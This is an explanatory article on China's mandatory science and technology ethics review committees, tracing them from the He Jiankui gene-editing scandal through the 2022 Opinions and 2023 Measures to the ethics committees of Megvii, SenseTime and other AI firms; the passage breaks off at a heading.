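# China's mandatory science and technology ethics review committees in AI companies

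## From the gene-editing scandal to a national ethics policy, 2018 to 2022

China requires some universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to have an internal committee review the ethics of their research projects before work begins. The requirement applies if they work in fields such as life sciences, medicine or artificial intelligence (AI) and their research touches sensitive areas of "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理). This is the Chinese policy term for the values and rules of conduct that research and technology development must follow. The requirement dates from March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). Trial Measures in force since 1 December 2023 (the 2023 Measures) set out the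 review procedure, and in April 2026 ten government departments published separate measures for AI (the 2026 AI Measures). A few AI firms, including Megvii and SenseTime, had formed their own committees from 2019.

An ethics review committee reads a project plan and can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. It can also stop work already under way. The model comes from medical research, where a doctor who runs a trial wants a result, may own shares in the company behind the trial, and knows far more about the risks than the volunteers do. People without a stake in the study therefore review the plan first. They check whether the likely benefit justifies the risk and whether volunteers can tell from the consent form what they are agreeing to. American hospitals and universities call such a body an institutional review board. Congress made the boards standard in 1974, two years after the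 press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated.

China had a similar arrangement on paper well before 2018. *On Gene Edited Babies* (Library of Congress, 2018) traces it to 2003 guidelines that required hospitals and institutes working on human embryonic stem cells to form committees with members from biology, medicine, law and the social sciences. A 2016 rule extended ethical review to all biomedical research involving humans. Few institutions outside medicine had an ethics body. *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* (Zhang, 2019) cites a 2018 survey of 324 institutions by the China Association for Science and Technology, which found that 87.5 percent of medical institutions had one, compared with 17.6 percent of universities, 5.4 percent of research institutes and 1 percent of companies.

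### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect cells, because the girls' father carried the virus. Investigators in Guangdong province released preliminary findings two months later. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), He Jiankui had recruited eight couples with a fake ethical review certificate. China did not allow people with HIV to use assisted reproduction, so he had other people take the volunteers' blood tests. Two of the women became pregnant.

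He Jiankui wrote in a manuscript that the ethics committee of the Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital had approved the study in March 2017 after a full discussion of risks and benefits, as *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* recounts. The hospital's owner suspected forged signatures and said the committee had never met on the project, according to the Oman Observer's *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. The hospital's former director of medical affairs, whose name was on the approval form, denied signing it and said colleagues also named there had never seen it, the South China Morning Post reported in *‘We’re in the dark’*.

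On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Of his two collaborators from medical institutes, one received two years and the other a suspended 18 months. By then a third edited baby had been born. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reported that the three were convicted of illegal medical practice because none of them was qualified to work as a doctor. The court also considered the forged review papers, but illegal medical practice was the crime it could convict them of. The Library of Congress had noted a year earlier that the 2003 guidelines contained no penalties and that the rules on assisted reproduction capped fines on medical institutions at 30,000 yuan.

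The simplest explanation for why hospital-level review did not stop He Jiankui is that, according to the investigators, no committee ever met. A real committee would have had many reasons to object. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) noted in *Making sense of it all* that the consent form called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research", and that He Jiankui did not tell the couples about safe existing ways to keep the father's HIV from reaching a child, such as washing the sperm before fertilisation.

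But forgery was only part of the problem, because nobody was in a position to notice it. The university could approve only animal trials, and the deputy director of its biology department's ethics committee told the South China Morning Post that it had sent He Jiankui to find an outside body, such as a hospital. He applied to the clinical trial registry only weeks before the news broke, long after recruiting the couples, according to Caixin Global's *Researcher Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* (2018). The court found that the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know the embryos had been edited, according to Sixth Tone. In The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, the sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei attribute this to fragmented governance. They write that he got past four separate institutions,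 and that Chinese institutions often have little idea what the others are doing.

A hospital committee might also have approved the experiment. An unnamed government researcher told the South China Morning Post that any hospital could approve such an experiment if it wanted to. The researcher also claimed, wrongly, that no Chinese rule forbade gene-edited children; the technical standards for assisted reproduction banned genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. Even among honest committees, practice under the 2016 rule was uneven. In *《涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查规范》解读*, an explanatory note on a later local standard, the Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation conceded that institutions had read the rule's clauses differently and followed no uniform process.

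### What the bioethicists asked for

On 9 May 2019 the journal Nature published "Reboot ethics governance in China", a comment by the Chinese bioethicists Ruipeng Lei, Xiaomei Zhai, Wei Zhu and Renzong Qiu. They argued that Chinese researchers increasingly chased fame and fortune, encouraged by a system that over-rewarded being first. They also said that oversight was scattered among ministries and suffered from "staff incompetence or resistance", as quoted in *Chinese bioethicists call for ‘reboot’ of biomedical regulation* (2019). They wanted the State Council to take charge and violators to face severe penalties.

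Wang (2019) summarised their six practical proposals in *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*. Government should write ethical norms and interim rules before work on a new biotechnology begins. A national registry, open to the public, should hold each clinical trial's protocol and ethics approval. The National Health Commission should supervise every gene-editing and fertility centre, public or private. The other three dealt with sharing information about rules and research, with training, and with discrimination against disabled people.

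Three of the four went further that summer in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (Zhai, Lei and Qiu, 2019). They argued that self-regulation by scientists was necessary but insufficient, and that a project using an emerging biotechnology should need approval from a provincial or municipal committee and a national one, as well as the institution's own. They called this approach *lun li xian xing*, ethical thinking ahead of action. Li Zhenzhen, a science ethics expert at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, similarly argued for tiered review, telling China Daily that local hospitals "do not and should not have the power" to approve work that risky. Zhai supported the idea but admitted, in Zhang's report, that scientists had debated it for some time without agreeing.

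Extra tiers of review would have made the forgery harder, because someone outside the hospital would have had to handle the file, but they would do less to address the motive. Chen and colleagues doubted that the new rules and procedures after 2018 had changed the culture that encouraged He Jiankui's ambition. They pointed out that state television had celebrated his gene-sequencing machine in 2017, and that the People's Daily website had hailed the gene-edited babies as a historic breakthrough before deleting the item.

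### A commission, a statute and the 2022 Opinions

On 24 July 2019, the Party's committee for deepening reform approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, according to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019). Sources differ on when the body, now usually called the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, was established. According to Caixin Global's *How China is sharpening ethics rules for scientific research* (2023), the Party and state announced its establishment within a year of the scandal, while Zhang and Lei date its founding to 2020. The commission has since set up three subcommittees, for life sciences, medicine and artificial intelligence.

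The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, then adopted a revised Law on Progress of Science and Technology on 24 December 2021, effective 1 January 2022. (China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023) gives the year of the revision as 2023 in one passage and 2021 in another.) Article 103 provides for a national ethics commission. It also makes research institutes, universities and companies responsible for managing ethics in their own work and reviewing their projects, but leaves the procedures to other state rules.

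The 2022 Opinions followed in March. Wu (2022), in *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good*, called them the country's first national-level guideline of the kind. The CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) open with five requirements for governance:

- Ethics first: prevention at the source, with ethics built into the whole course of research and development.
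- Compliance with laws and regulations.
- Agile governance: early warning of risks, and norms that change as the technology does.
- A footing in national conditions, meaning China's stage of development and its culture.
- Open cooperation with other countries.

The Chinese for "ethics first" is 伦理先行, *lun li xian xing*, the phrase the three bioethicists had used in 2019. This doesn't prove that officials took it from them, though Qiu told Science that year that health officials had often accepted the bioethicists' suggestions when drafting rules. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *“Ethics first” reform for medical research in China*, also connect the policy to the gene-editing case. They think the case pushed China from reacting to scandals towards anticipating them.

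The policy then sets five principles for research itself: advance human wellbeing, respect the right to life, uphold fairness and justice, control risks reasonably, and stay open and transparent. Much of the detail would be familiar to a hospital ethics committee, such as participants' right to know and to choose, and the requirement that researchers use laboratory animals sparingly. Other parts apply well beyond medicine, such as the instruction to prevent discrimination between social groups and to avoid endangering "societal security".

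The Opinions place the main responsibility on the organisation doing the work, including companies. Any scientific or technological activity needs an ethical risk assessment or a review, and anything involving humans or laboratory animals needs the committee's approval. An organisation that cannot form a committee must commission another organisation's. High-risk activities face further requirements, including registration and a review of the committee's decision by outside experts. These requirements partly provide the tiered review that Li and the bioethicists had wanted.

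Under the Chinese text of the Opinions, reprinted in the policy compilation *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, an organisation must have a committee if it works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research content touches a sensitive area. The common English translation, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gets this slightly wrong. It applies the duty to organisations active in such fields "or whose research involves" sensitive areas, which would mean that every AI company needs a committee. The Opinions don't define "sensitive", so a company has a good deal of room to decide that its research isn't sensitive.

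### Why ministry measures had to follow

A Party and State Council "opinion" is a policy directive issued by the two bodies' general offices. It is not legislation, which in China consists mainly of laws from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, administrative regulations from the State Council, and rules from ministries and local authorities. An opinion is an order to officials, and this one came with a notice that all regions and departments must carry it out. The Party leadership's backing gives it more political weight than a ministry could, but authorities cannot fine a company based on an opinion alone.

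The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology titled its 2021 draft *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The final version dropped the word "Guiding", which CSET's translators read as a step down in authority. They may be right, but the bodies that issued the final version rank far above the ministry.

Under the Opinions, authorities or employers can order work to stop, recover grants, revoke honours, cancel professional qualifications and bar people from government-funded research for a time. Most of these penalties would hurt a scientist at a public university, but a private AI company spending its own money has less to lose, unless some other law applies. The rules in force in 2018 had a similar weakness. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* argues that the rules He Jiankui broke were ministry-level documents that carried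 little binding force or punishment.

The Opinions call for a registration system, a list of high-risk activities and standards for setting up committees, but provide none of them. They also do not specify how many members a committee needs, what a researcher must submit or how long a decision may take. The 2023 Measures fill in these details, and their first article, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, names both the revised law and the Opinions as their basis.

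### Why artificial intelligence is on the list

The Opinions do not explain why they group AI with life sciences and medicine. Their preamble says only that innovation is moving fast, ethical challenges are growing and governance is uneven across fields. The ministry's draft of July 2021 already listed the same three fields.

In February 2019 Li Zhenzhen had already named AI, with genetics and the biosciences, among the fields that badly needed stronger ethics oversight. Zhai, Lei and Qiu discussed AI that summer, but as a medical technology, warning that systems trained on health and behavioural data could build in racist or sexist assumptions. The survey finding that 1 percent of companies had ethics bodies would have given officials a practical reason to extend oversight beyond hospitals, though no published account shows them citing it. The link between the edited babies and a general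 system of ethics governance is well documented, but the explanation for extending that system to AI companies is mostly inference. No source identifies an AI incident that prompted the extension or an official who argued for it.

AI was added to the Opinions, but the text was not adapted to it. The term appears three times, always in the same list of three fields, and the Opinions do not mention algorithms, training data or automated decisions.

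## Ethics committees at Megvii, SenseTime and other Chinese technology firms

Megvii and SenseTime, which built their businesses on facial recognition, both had AI ethics committees at least two years before the 2022 Opinions told firms in their field to form one. Megvii announced its committee while preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, when it needed to reassure investors. SenseTime said it was responding to the leadership's plans for a national ethics commission. Alibaba, Ant Group and Baidu announced committees after the national policy was in place.

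### Megvii's criteria and its share prospectus

Three Tsinghua University graduates founded Megvii in Beijing in 2011. In the first half of 2019 its identity-checking platform, Face++, handled about 2.4 million requests a day from more than 1,100 corporate customers, according to Dai, in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. On 8 July that year Megvii (2019) released six principles, which it calls in Chinese its AI application criteria (人工智能应用准则):

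- Legitimacy: obey the law and generally accepted ethical principles, and improve the wellbeing of society. The pledge "we do not weaponize our technologies" comes under this heading.
- Human oversight: people should be able to supervise how AI develops and what it decides, and to intervene.
- Reliability and safety: developers should test AI extensively, monitor it rigorously and make it resistant to attack.
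- Fairness and diversity: developers should minimise bias from data and algorithms, and AI should be available to everyone regardless of age, gender or race.
- Accountability and correction: AI systems should be auditable, and the company should admit and fix errors promptly.
- Data security and privacy: the company should strictly protect users' personal information and store it securely.

Much of this was already common ground. Shang (2019), in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker*, pointed out that a committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology had issued eight principles a month earlier. The pledge on weapons was more distinctive, but Megvii did not explain what it counted as weaponising, and a police camera network is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The fairness principle has a similar gap. It deals with biased results and unequal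 access, so software that accurately sorted people by ethnicity would not obviously break it.

In late August 2019 Megvii filed the prospectus for its Hong Kong share sale, which might have raised $1 billion. The prospectus had a separate section on ethics, according to finews.asia's *Chinese AI Firm Assures Ethics With Standalone Section in IPO Prospectus*, and the number of principles had grown from six to eight. Megvii said it had set up an AI ethics committee with external members to review ethical issues in the company and the wider industry, Quartz reported. The committee would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations, and employees could report suspected wrongdoing to it in confidence, Dai wrote.

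"Decisions and recommendations" might mean that the committee could stop a sale, or only that it could advise against one. The whistleblowing channel may have been more useful, because project review works only if someone tells the reviewers that a project exists. Review failed in the He Jiankui case because the reviewers were not told.

Megvii also required its customers to promise not to use its technology for illegal or inappropriate purposes, including infringing human rights, and included the same promise in the terms of use for Face++. The promise gives the company grounds to cut off a customer who breaks it. It is less useful when the customer is a police force whose surveillance is lawful in China, because Megvii and the police would have to agree on what infringes human rights.

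The timing suggests that concern for its reputation was a large part of Megvii's motive. The campaign group Human Rights Watch had accused the company that spring of being involved in an app used for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. The group later reversed the claim. By then there were rumours that the United States might blacklist Megvii, and Fortune (2019) presented the committee, the whistleblowing procedure and the customer pledge as a response to the company's reputation. Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, told investors that these were "real policies, not mere words".

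At a conference in July 2020, Yin said that Megvii had become the first AI company in China with an AI governance committee in July 2019, according to Xinmin Weekly (2020). Yin gave a commercial reason, saying that AI kept coming into conflict with ethics and the law, and that a company that did not defuse these "time bombs" could be destroyed. The July 2019 date is somewhat uncertain. Megvii's announcement of its principles that month does not mention a committee, and in late August Fortune described the company as still setting one up. Even an August 2019 start would put Megvii's committee several months before SenseTime's.

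Megvii did not complete its Hong Kong listing, so it never came under the exchange's annual reporting rules. This is probably one reason much less public information exists about its ethics committee than about SenseTime's.

### Who sits on SenseTime's committee

SenseTime was founded in 2014 and has been listed in Hong Kong since December 2021. In 2019, it began researching AI ethics and collecting cases of AI causing harm. In a practice report from late 2022, SenseTime said it had formally established its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020 and called itself one of the first companies in the industry to form such a body. This is compatible with Megvii's claim, since SenseTime did not say it was the first.

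As of 2022, SenseTime's ethics committee reported to the board of directors. It had six members, one fewer than the 2023 Measures required. Four were senior executives with backgrounds in technology, engineering, law and ethics, and two were outside experts. The company's more recent reports mention senior executives and experts from industry and academia but don't give the number of members. The committee's chair, Zhang Wang, is a SenseTime vice president.

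SenseTime did not name the two outside experts in the practice report, but it did name the report's steering group, which consisted of eight company executives and two academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. SenseTime has a seat on the partnership committee of the Tsinghua institute that Xue heads, and it co-founded the research centre on law and AI ethics that Ji directs. Xue is also an independent non-executive director of SenseTime and chairs its corporate governance committee, according to the company's *Annual Report 2025*.

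Hospital committees bring in outsiders because outsiders have no stake in the result. SenseTime wrote that it relies on universities because it is a business and not a research institute for ethics. That is reasonable, and none of this is improper, but it is harder to be confident that a company's academic advisers have no stake when they also work with the company in several other ways.

### How SenseTime reviews a product

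SenseTime introduced its product review system in 2021. It first divided its three principles (sustainable development, putting people first and keeping technology under control) into 11 indicators, such as privacy, lack of bias and respect for human rights, and then into 36 more specific ones. In 2022 it added five risk ratings, E0 to E4. SenseTime's sustainability report for 2025 defines these ratings by a product's effect on its users' safety, individual rights, market fairness, public safety and ecological security.

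| Rating | Which products | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no risk | Those without machine learning or AI functions | No ethics review |
| E1, low risk | Those with no significant effect | Mainly self-assessment |
| E2, medium risk | Those with an indirect or potentially significant effect | Specialised assessment |
| E3, high risk | Those with a direct effect | Strict review throughout |
| E4, prohibited | Those that break the law or depart from SenseTime's ethical principles | Redesign or termination |

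SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), a brochure by its ethics committee, describes the review procedure. A business team that wants to start a product opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a self-assessment for the design stage. The ethics team uses the self-assessment to rate the product and sends back a checklist of what it will examine during development. If the rating is E4, the business team must abandon or redesign the product.

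Before release, the business team supplies the information on the checklist and the ethics team reviews it. A product that fails cannot go on sale until the business team has fixed the problems and the product has passed a second review. After release, the ethics team monitors or spot-checks E2 and E3 products. It may ask the business team for documents or for help surveying customers. Its findings inform later versions of the product and the review standards.

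According to the brochure, SenseTime can reject a proposal, halt a project in development or withdraw a product already in use. On paper, this is stronger than an advisory role. It also goes beyond the medical model in one respect, because SenseTime keeps checking products after they reach customers.

The committee itself probably sees few of these products, since a handful of executives and professors could hardly review each one at a company that releases many. SenseTime says the committee sets strategy, approves policy and makes major decisions, while a secretariat runs daily business and working groups carry out the reviews. In 2022 the company also had risk contacts inside its business units and a separate review group. Employees therefore do most of the reviewing, and the outside members' influence depends on which cases reach them.

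The procedure also depends on honest answers from the business team that wants to launch the product. That team describes the product first, and if it is rated E1, the team also does most of the later checking. The ethics team decides the rating, so the business team can't declare its own product harmless, but it could leave a problematic use out of its description.

The boundary between E3 and E4 is also unclear. A facial-recognition system for the police directly affects individual rights and public safety, which would seem to place it in E3, where projects are closely reviewed but allowed. To prohibit it, the ethics team would have to find that it broke the law or the company's principles. Those principles include human rights and the unbiased use of technology, but also respect for differences in history, culture and social development between countries, which a reviewer could read as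 a reason to defer to the government of the place where the customer operates.

SenseTime has not published figures showing how strict its reviewers are. The practice report, the brochure and the ethics chapters of the 2024 and 2025 sustainability reports contain no count of products reviewed, sent back, rejected or withdrawn. The company does publish other figures. By the end of 2024 it had contributed to 34 standards on AI ethics, 13 of them international, according to its *Sustainability Report 2024*. A rejection count would show whether SenseTime uses its power to block products, but it would not fully measure strictness, because a team that expects a refusal may drop its idea before filing a ticket.

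In 2024 a third party audited SenseTime's governance system, review platform, review standards and some of its review projects. SenseTime said it would use the results to improve its process, but did not describe them. In January 2025 it passed a pilot certification of ethics committee management systems, run by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The certification is better evidence than the company's own description, although a committee with a sound management system can still make poor decisions.

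SenseTime has also revised the committee's charter, introduced a policy on external members, and set safety rules for large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and image generators. In the brochure, it concedes that existing ethics tests do not fully cover the new risks of these models, such as false information and users tricking a model into producing harmful output. One of its goals for 2026 and 2027 is to publish reports on its ethics reviews. If these include individual cases or totals, they will fill the largest gap in what the company has disclosed.

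### Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent

The larger internet companies set up ethics committees later. In September 2022, six months after the Opinions, Alibaba announced a technology ethics governance committee with outside experts as advisers. Its financial affiliate Ant Group announced an advisory committee of outside experts in 2023, and Baidu formed a technology ethics committee the same year.

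An advisory committee can have more independent members than an internal one, because its members don't need to work for the company or know its products in detail. But it can't approve or refuse a project, so a company with outside advisers still needs an internal body that can.

Before the Opinions, Tencent argued in a white paper, which Xinmin Weekly summarised in 2020, that regulating AI too early or too heavily could weaken a country's competitiveness. It wanted pilot schemes and safe harbours, which protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions. Ethics committees inside companies fit this preference for light regulation fairly well, since they leave the first judgement to the company.

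### The Entity List and the Uyghur recognition test

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii and SenseTime on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling most US technology to listed companies without a licence. The department accused them, along with other Chinese companies and public security bodies, of involvement in the repression and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii said there were no grounds for the decision. SenseTime said it was deeply disappointed and would work with the authorities to resolve the matter.

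The listing soon affected Megvii's share sale. The Hong Kong exchange asked further questions in November, including whether the company had properly disclosed the risk of US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019). An online campaign had been urging people to complain to the exchange.

Neither committee can fairly be blamed for failing to prevent the work behind the listing, since Megvii's was at most a few months old and SenseTime's did not yet exist. Huawei's 2018 test of Megvii's facial-recognition software also predated both committees. The Washington Post reported the test in December 2020, based on a Huawei document found by the surveillance research firm IPVM. Huawei had run the software on its own equipment, and one of the functions tested was an alert when a camera picked out a Uyghur face. Huawei replied that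 this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, which is hard to reconcile with the function in the document.

Both committees could have reviewed such work afterwards, but neither company has published anything showing that its committee did. In January 2020, three months after the US listing, Megvii opened a research institute for AI governance and released a list of ten controversies, which Finet's *全球十大AI治理事件* (2020) reproduces. The list included California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras and a Stanford study that tried to identify gay people from photographs. It left out Xinjiang and the recognition of ethnic groups. The list shows which subjects Megvii was willing to discuss in public, although the institute is not the ethics committee.

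The events of December 2021 are a fairer test for SenseTime, because its committee was almost two years old by then. The US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, alleging that it had developed software to identify people's ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded. It postponed its share sale (Fortune, 2021), then listed at the end of the month. SenseTime's practice report, published the following year, included human rights and lack of bias among its indicators but did not mention the Treasury's allegation or any review of the products concerned.

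The lack of published decisions doesn't prove that the companies' ethics committees ignored the issue, since hospital ethics committees also keep most of their discussions private. But the companies had a reason to disclose any contract they had refused on ethical grounds, because it would have been a good answer to the US government. Neither company mentioned one in its replies.

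## The 2023 Measures: who must have a committee and how a review works

The 2023 Measures turned the duty in the Opinions into a procedure with a quorum, a voting rule and deadlines. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) released a draft on 4 April 2023 and the final text on 8 October. Nine other bodies signed it, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. According to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), the official aim was to fix unclear responsibilities and non-standard procedures.

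### Which companies need a committee

Article 2 determines which projects need a review. It covers research with human participants, including research that only uses people's personal data, and research on laboratory animals. It also covers work that involves neither but may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Michael Tan and Julian Sun of the law firm Taylor Wessing conclude in *China: Latest rules impacting AI use* that almost all research and development using AI falls within this article.

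Article 4 is narrower and determines which organisations need their own committee. As in the Opinions, an organisation needs one if it works in a field such as AI and its research touches a "sensitive" area. The article still does not define "sensitive".

Lawyers have read the article in different ways. Gu, You and colleagues (2023), in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, think the duty to form a committee falls on companies that work in sensitive areas and have a substantial need for reviews, such as developers of drugs and medical devices. They regret that officials did not draw a clearer boundary. *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, from the rival firm Zhong Lun, is stricter. It says AI companies are legally required to form a committee, and leaves out the condition about sensitivity. Tan and Sun accept that the term is imprecise, but advise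 companies to set up a committee rather than argue that their research isn't sensitive.

Zhong Lun's reading goes further than the text, but the advice to be cautious is sensible. A company that recognises faces for the police could hardly claim that its research isn't sensitive, while one that schedules warehouse deliveries probably could. A company building a customer-service chatbot has to decide for itself whether its research is sensitive. It needs nobody's approval, and if it decides against a committee it has nothing to register, so the authorities may never learn that it considered the question.

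An organisation without its own committee must still get a review for every project that Article 2 covers. Article 13, like the Opinions, requires it to commission another organisation's committee. Companies also have a commercial reason to have their own. Zhong Lun reported in 2023 that a working ethics committee had become an important criterion when AI companies register their algorithms with the authorities.

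### Who sits on the committee

A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair. They must include technical experts, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, members of different genders and members from outside the organisation. In an ethnic autonomous area, at least one member must also know local conditions. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years.

The Measures set no minimum share for outsiders. A committee of six employees and one outside professor would probably satisfy the wording, and the company could make an executive the chair.

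The committee writes the company's review rules, advises researchers, reviews their projects and monitors them until they end. It also trains staff, receives complaints and helps to investigate them. The company must give it staff, office space and money, and ensure that it works independently.

### What reviewers check in data and algorithms

Every project must have scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to its benefits. Article 15(5) adds standards for work with data and algorithms:

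- The handling of data complies with national rules on data security and personal information.
- The company has suitable plans for monitoring data risks and responding to emergencies.
- The design, implementation and use of algorithms, models and systems follow principles such as fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability.
- The assessment of ethical risks is reasonable, and the protection of users' rights is comprehensive.

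The official Chinese text also requires algorithms to meet "relevant state requirements", a phrase missing from CSET's translation. Reviewers therefore have to check a project against China's other AI rules as well as ethical principles.

The data standards refer to existing law, so a reviewer can look up what they require. The algorithm standards are much less specific. If a medical system misses serious illness more often in women than in men, each committee has to decide how the company should measure the difference and how large it must be before the system counts as unfair, because Article 15(5) specifies neither.

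### One project from start to finish

Suppose an AI company wants to build a triage system for hospital emergency departments. The software would rank patients by urgency and reorder the queue without waiting for a nurse to agree. The company plans to train it on old patient records. Under the Measures, the project would go through these steps:

1. **Risk assessment.** The project leader assesses the ethical risks, using a method that the committee has written. The project needs a review because it uses patients' data and could harm their health.
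2. **Application.** The leader submits the project plan, its likely risks and the emergency measures. The file also covers the team's experience and ethics training, funding, conflicts of interest, the source of the data and any consent forms. If documents are missing, the committee must name them all at once.
3. **Meeting.** At least five members attend, drawn from the different categories that the Measures require. They can question the leader and invite specialists, who do not vote.
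4. **Vote.** A decision needs two-thirds of the members present, which means four out of five. They can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask to see it again after changes, or reject it. They normally have 30 days from accepting the application.
5. **Expert re-review.** The committee approves the project but finds it on the official list of activities that need a second review. The company therefore applies to the responsible provincial department or national ministry, which convenes a panel of at least five experts. Nobody from the company's committee may sit on it. Two-thirds of the whole panel must agree, and the department normally replies within 30 days.
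6. **Final decision.** The committee makes its decision on the basis of the panel's opinion. If the panel has refused, the company cannot lawfully start.
7. **Registration.** Within 30 days of approval, the company enters the project plan and the results of both reviews on the registration platform, a national online system that MOST runs.
8. **Follow-up.** The committee checks the project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for projects that are not on the list. By 31 March each year, the company reports on the committee's work and on its listed projects.

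The two reviews would take about two months if everyone kept to the normal limits, plus the time to prepare each application. The committee can extend its deadline in special circumstances. If it rejects the project, its leader can appeal only to the same committee.

A hospital that takes part in the research may need a review too, because the health-sector review rules of February 2023 cover medical research that uses health records. Gu and colleagues expect both sets of rules to apply, with the health rules taking priority where the two differ. Whichever committee reviews the work will need people who understand the software, and Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析*, recommend including software engineers and computer scientists in reviews of medical AI.

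A large committee can approve a project with fewer votes under the 2023 Measures than under the health rules. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024) points out that the health rules require the votes of more than half of all members, present or not. On a committee of 15, that is eight votes. Under the 2023 Measures, five of the 15 could meet and four of those five could approve the project. Zhou and colleagues think this suits new and small organisations, which might otherwise struggle to hold a valid meeting. It also means that four employees at such a meeting can outvote the only outsider present.

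The expert panel examines whether the committee's opinion complied with the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, rather than repeating the review. It can only agree or disagree with the opinion. The Measures require it to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science. A panel could use that requirement to excuse a risk in a field where China wants to catch up.

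A simplified procedure lets some projects skip the full meeting. The chair picks at least two members to handle minimal-risk projects, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up checks where little has changed. These members can approve a project but not refuse it. If they give a negative opinion, have doubts or disagree, the project goes to a full meeting. Minimal risk means the risks of daily life or of a health check-up. This definition comes from medicine and is harder to apply to software that ranks job applicants than to a blood test.

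In an emergency such as an epidemic, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours, including any expert re-review. The Measures forbid lowering the standards because of the emergency.

### The seven activities that need expert re-review

The re-review list covers research and development in seven areas:

1. Synthesising new species with a major effect on human life and health, values or the environment.
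2. Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing these into individuals in an animal's womb.
3. Basic research that changes the genetic material in the nucleus, or the patterns of inheritance, of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation.
4. Clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces to treat neurological and mental illness.
5. Human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
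6. Algorithmic models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness.
7. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

MOST can change the list as needed. The Measures contain no test for deciding what belongs on it, but Zhong Lun names three considerations: how mature and controllable the technology is, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the work is necessary given who will use it.

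The Measures do not define "human-machine fusion." The term would plausibly cover a headset that reads brain signals and adjusts the wearer's mood, or a robotic limb that acts on its own predictions. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that people treat as a friend. The chatbot may affect emotions more than the headset does, but talking to a machine is not fusion in the ordinary sense, so a company could fairly argue that its chatbot is outside the item.

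The item on public opinion covers much more of the internet industry. It would apply to a news feed that decides what millions of people read, and probably to a public chatbot that answers political questions. CSET's translation covers systems that can either mobilise opinion or guide consciousness, while the Chinese text joins the two with "and". An app for organising crowds might mobilise opinion without guiding consciousness, so a company could argue that the item does not apply to it, though few companies would want to make that argument on such a politically sensitive subject.

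Self-driving cars, automatic controls in a chemical plant and the triage system above are natural examples of highly autonomous systems in risky settings. Whether a system needs expert review depends on what counts as "highly autonomous". If the triage software only suggested an order and a nurse had to confirm it, the company could say that the nurse made the decision. But a busy nurse might confirm every suggestion, and patients would then face much the same risk without an expert panel having reviewed the system.

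None of the items mentions the training of general-purpose models. Fusion systems and autonomous decision systems are particular kinds of product, so a general-purpose model would probably not qualify until someone built it into such a system. The item on public opinion fits better because it includes "models" and depends on what they can do, whatever their intended use. It could well cover a model meant for a public chatbot, but probably not one meant only for writing code.

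The company must seek approval before the work starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. The list also has no threshold for computing power and no item for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) observed that the country's governance tools were not being used against risks from the most advanced AI at the time, but could be in future.

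A model outside the list may still need an ordinary review by the company's committee, for example because its training data include personal information.

### What changed from the draft

The seven items are almost identical in the draft, which AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) reproduces in English. Other provisions did change:

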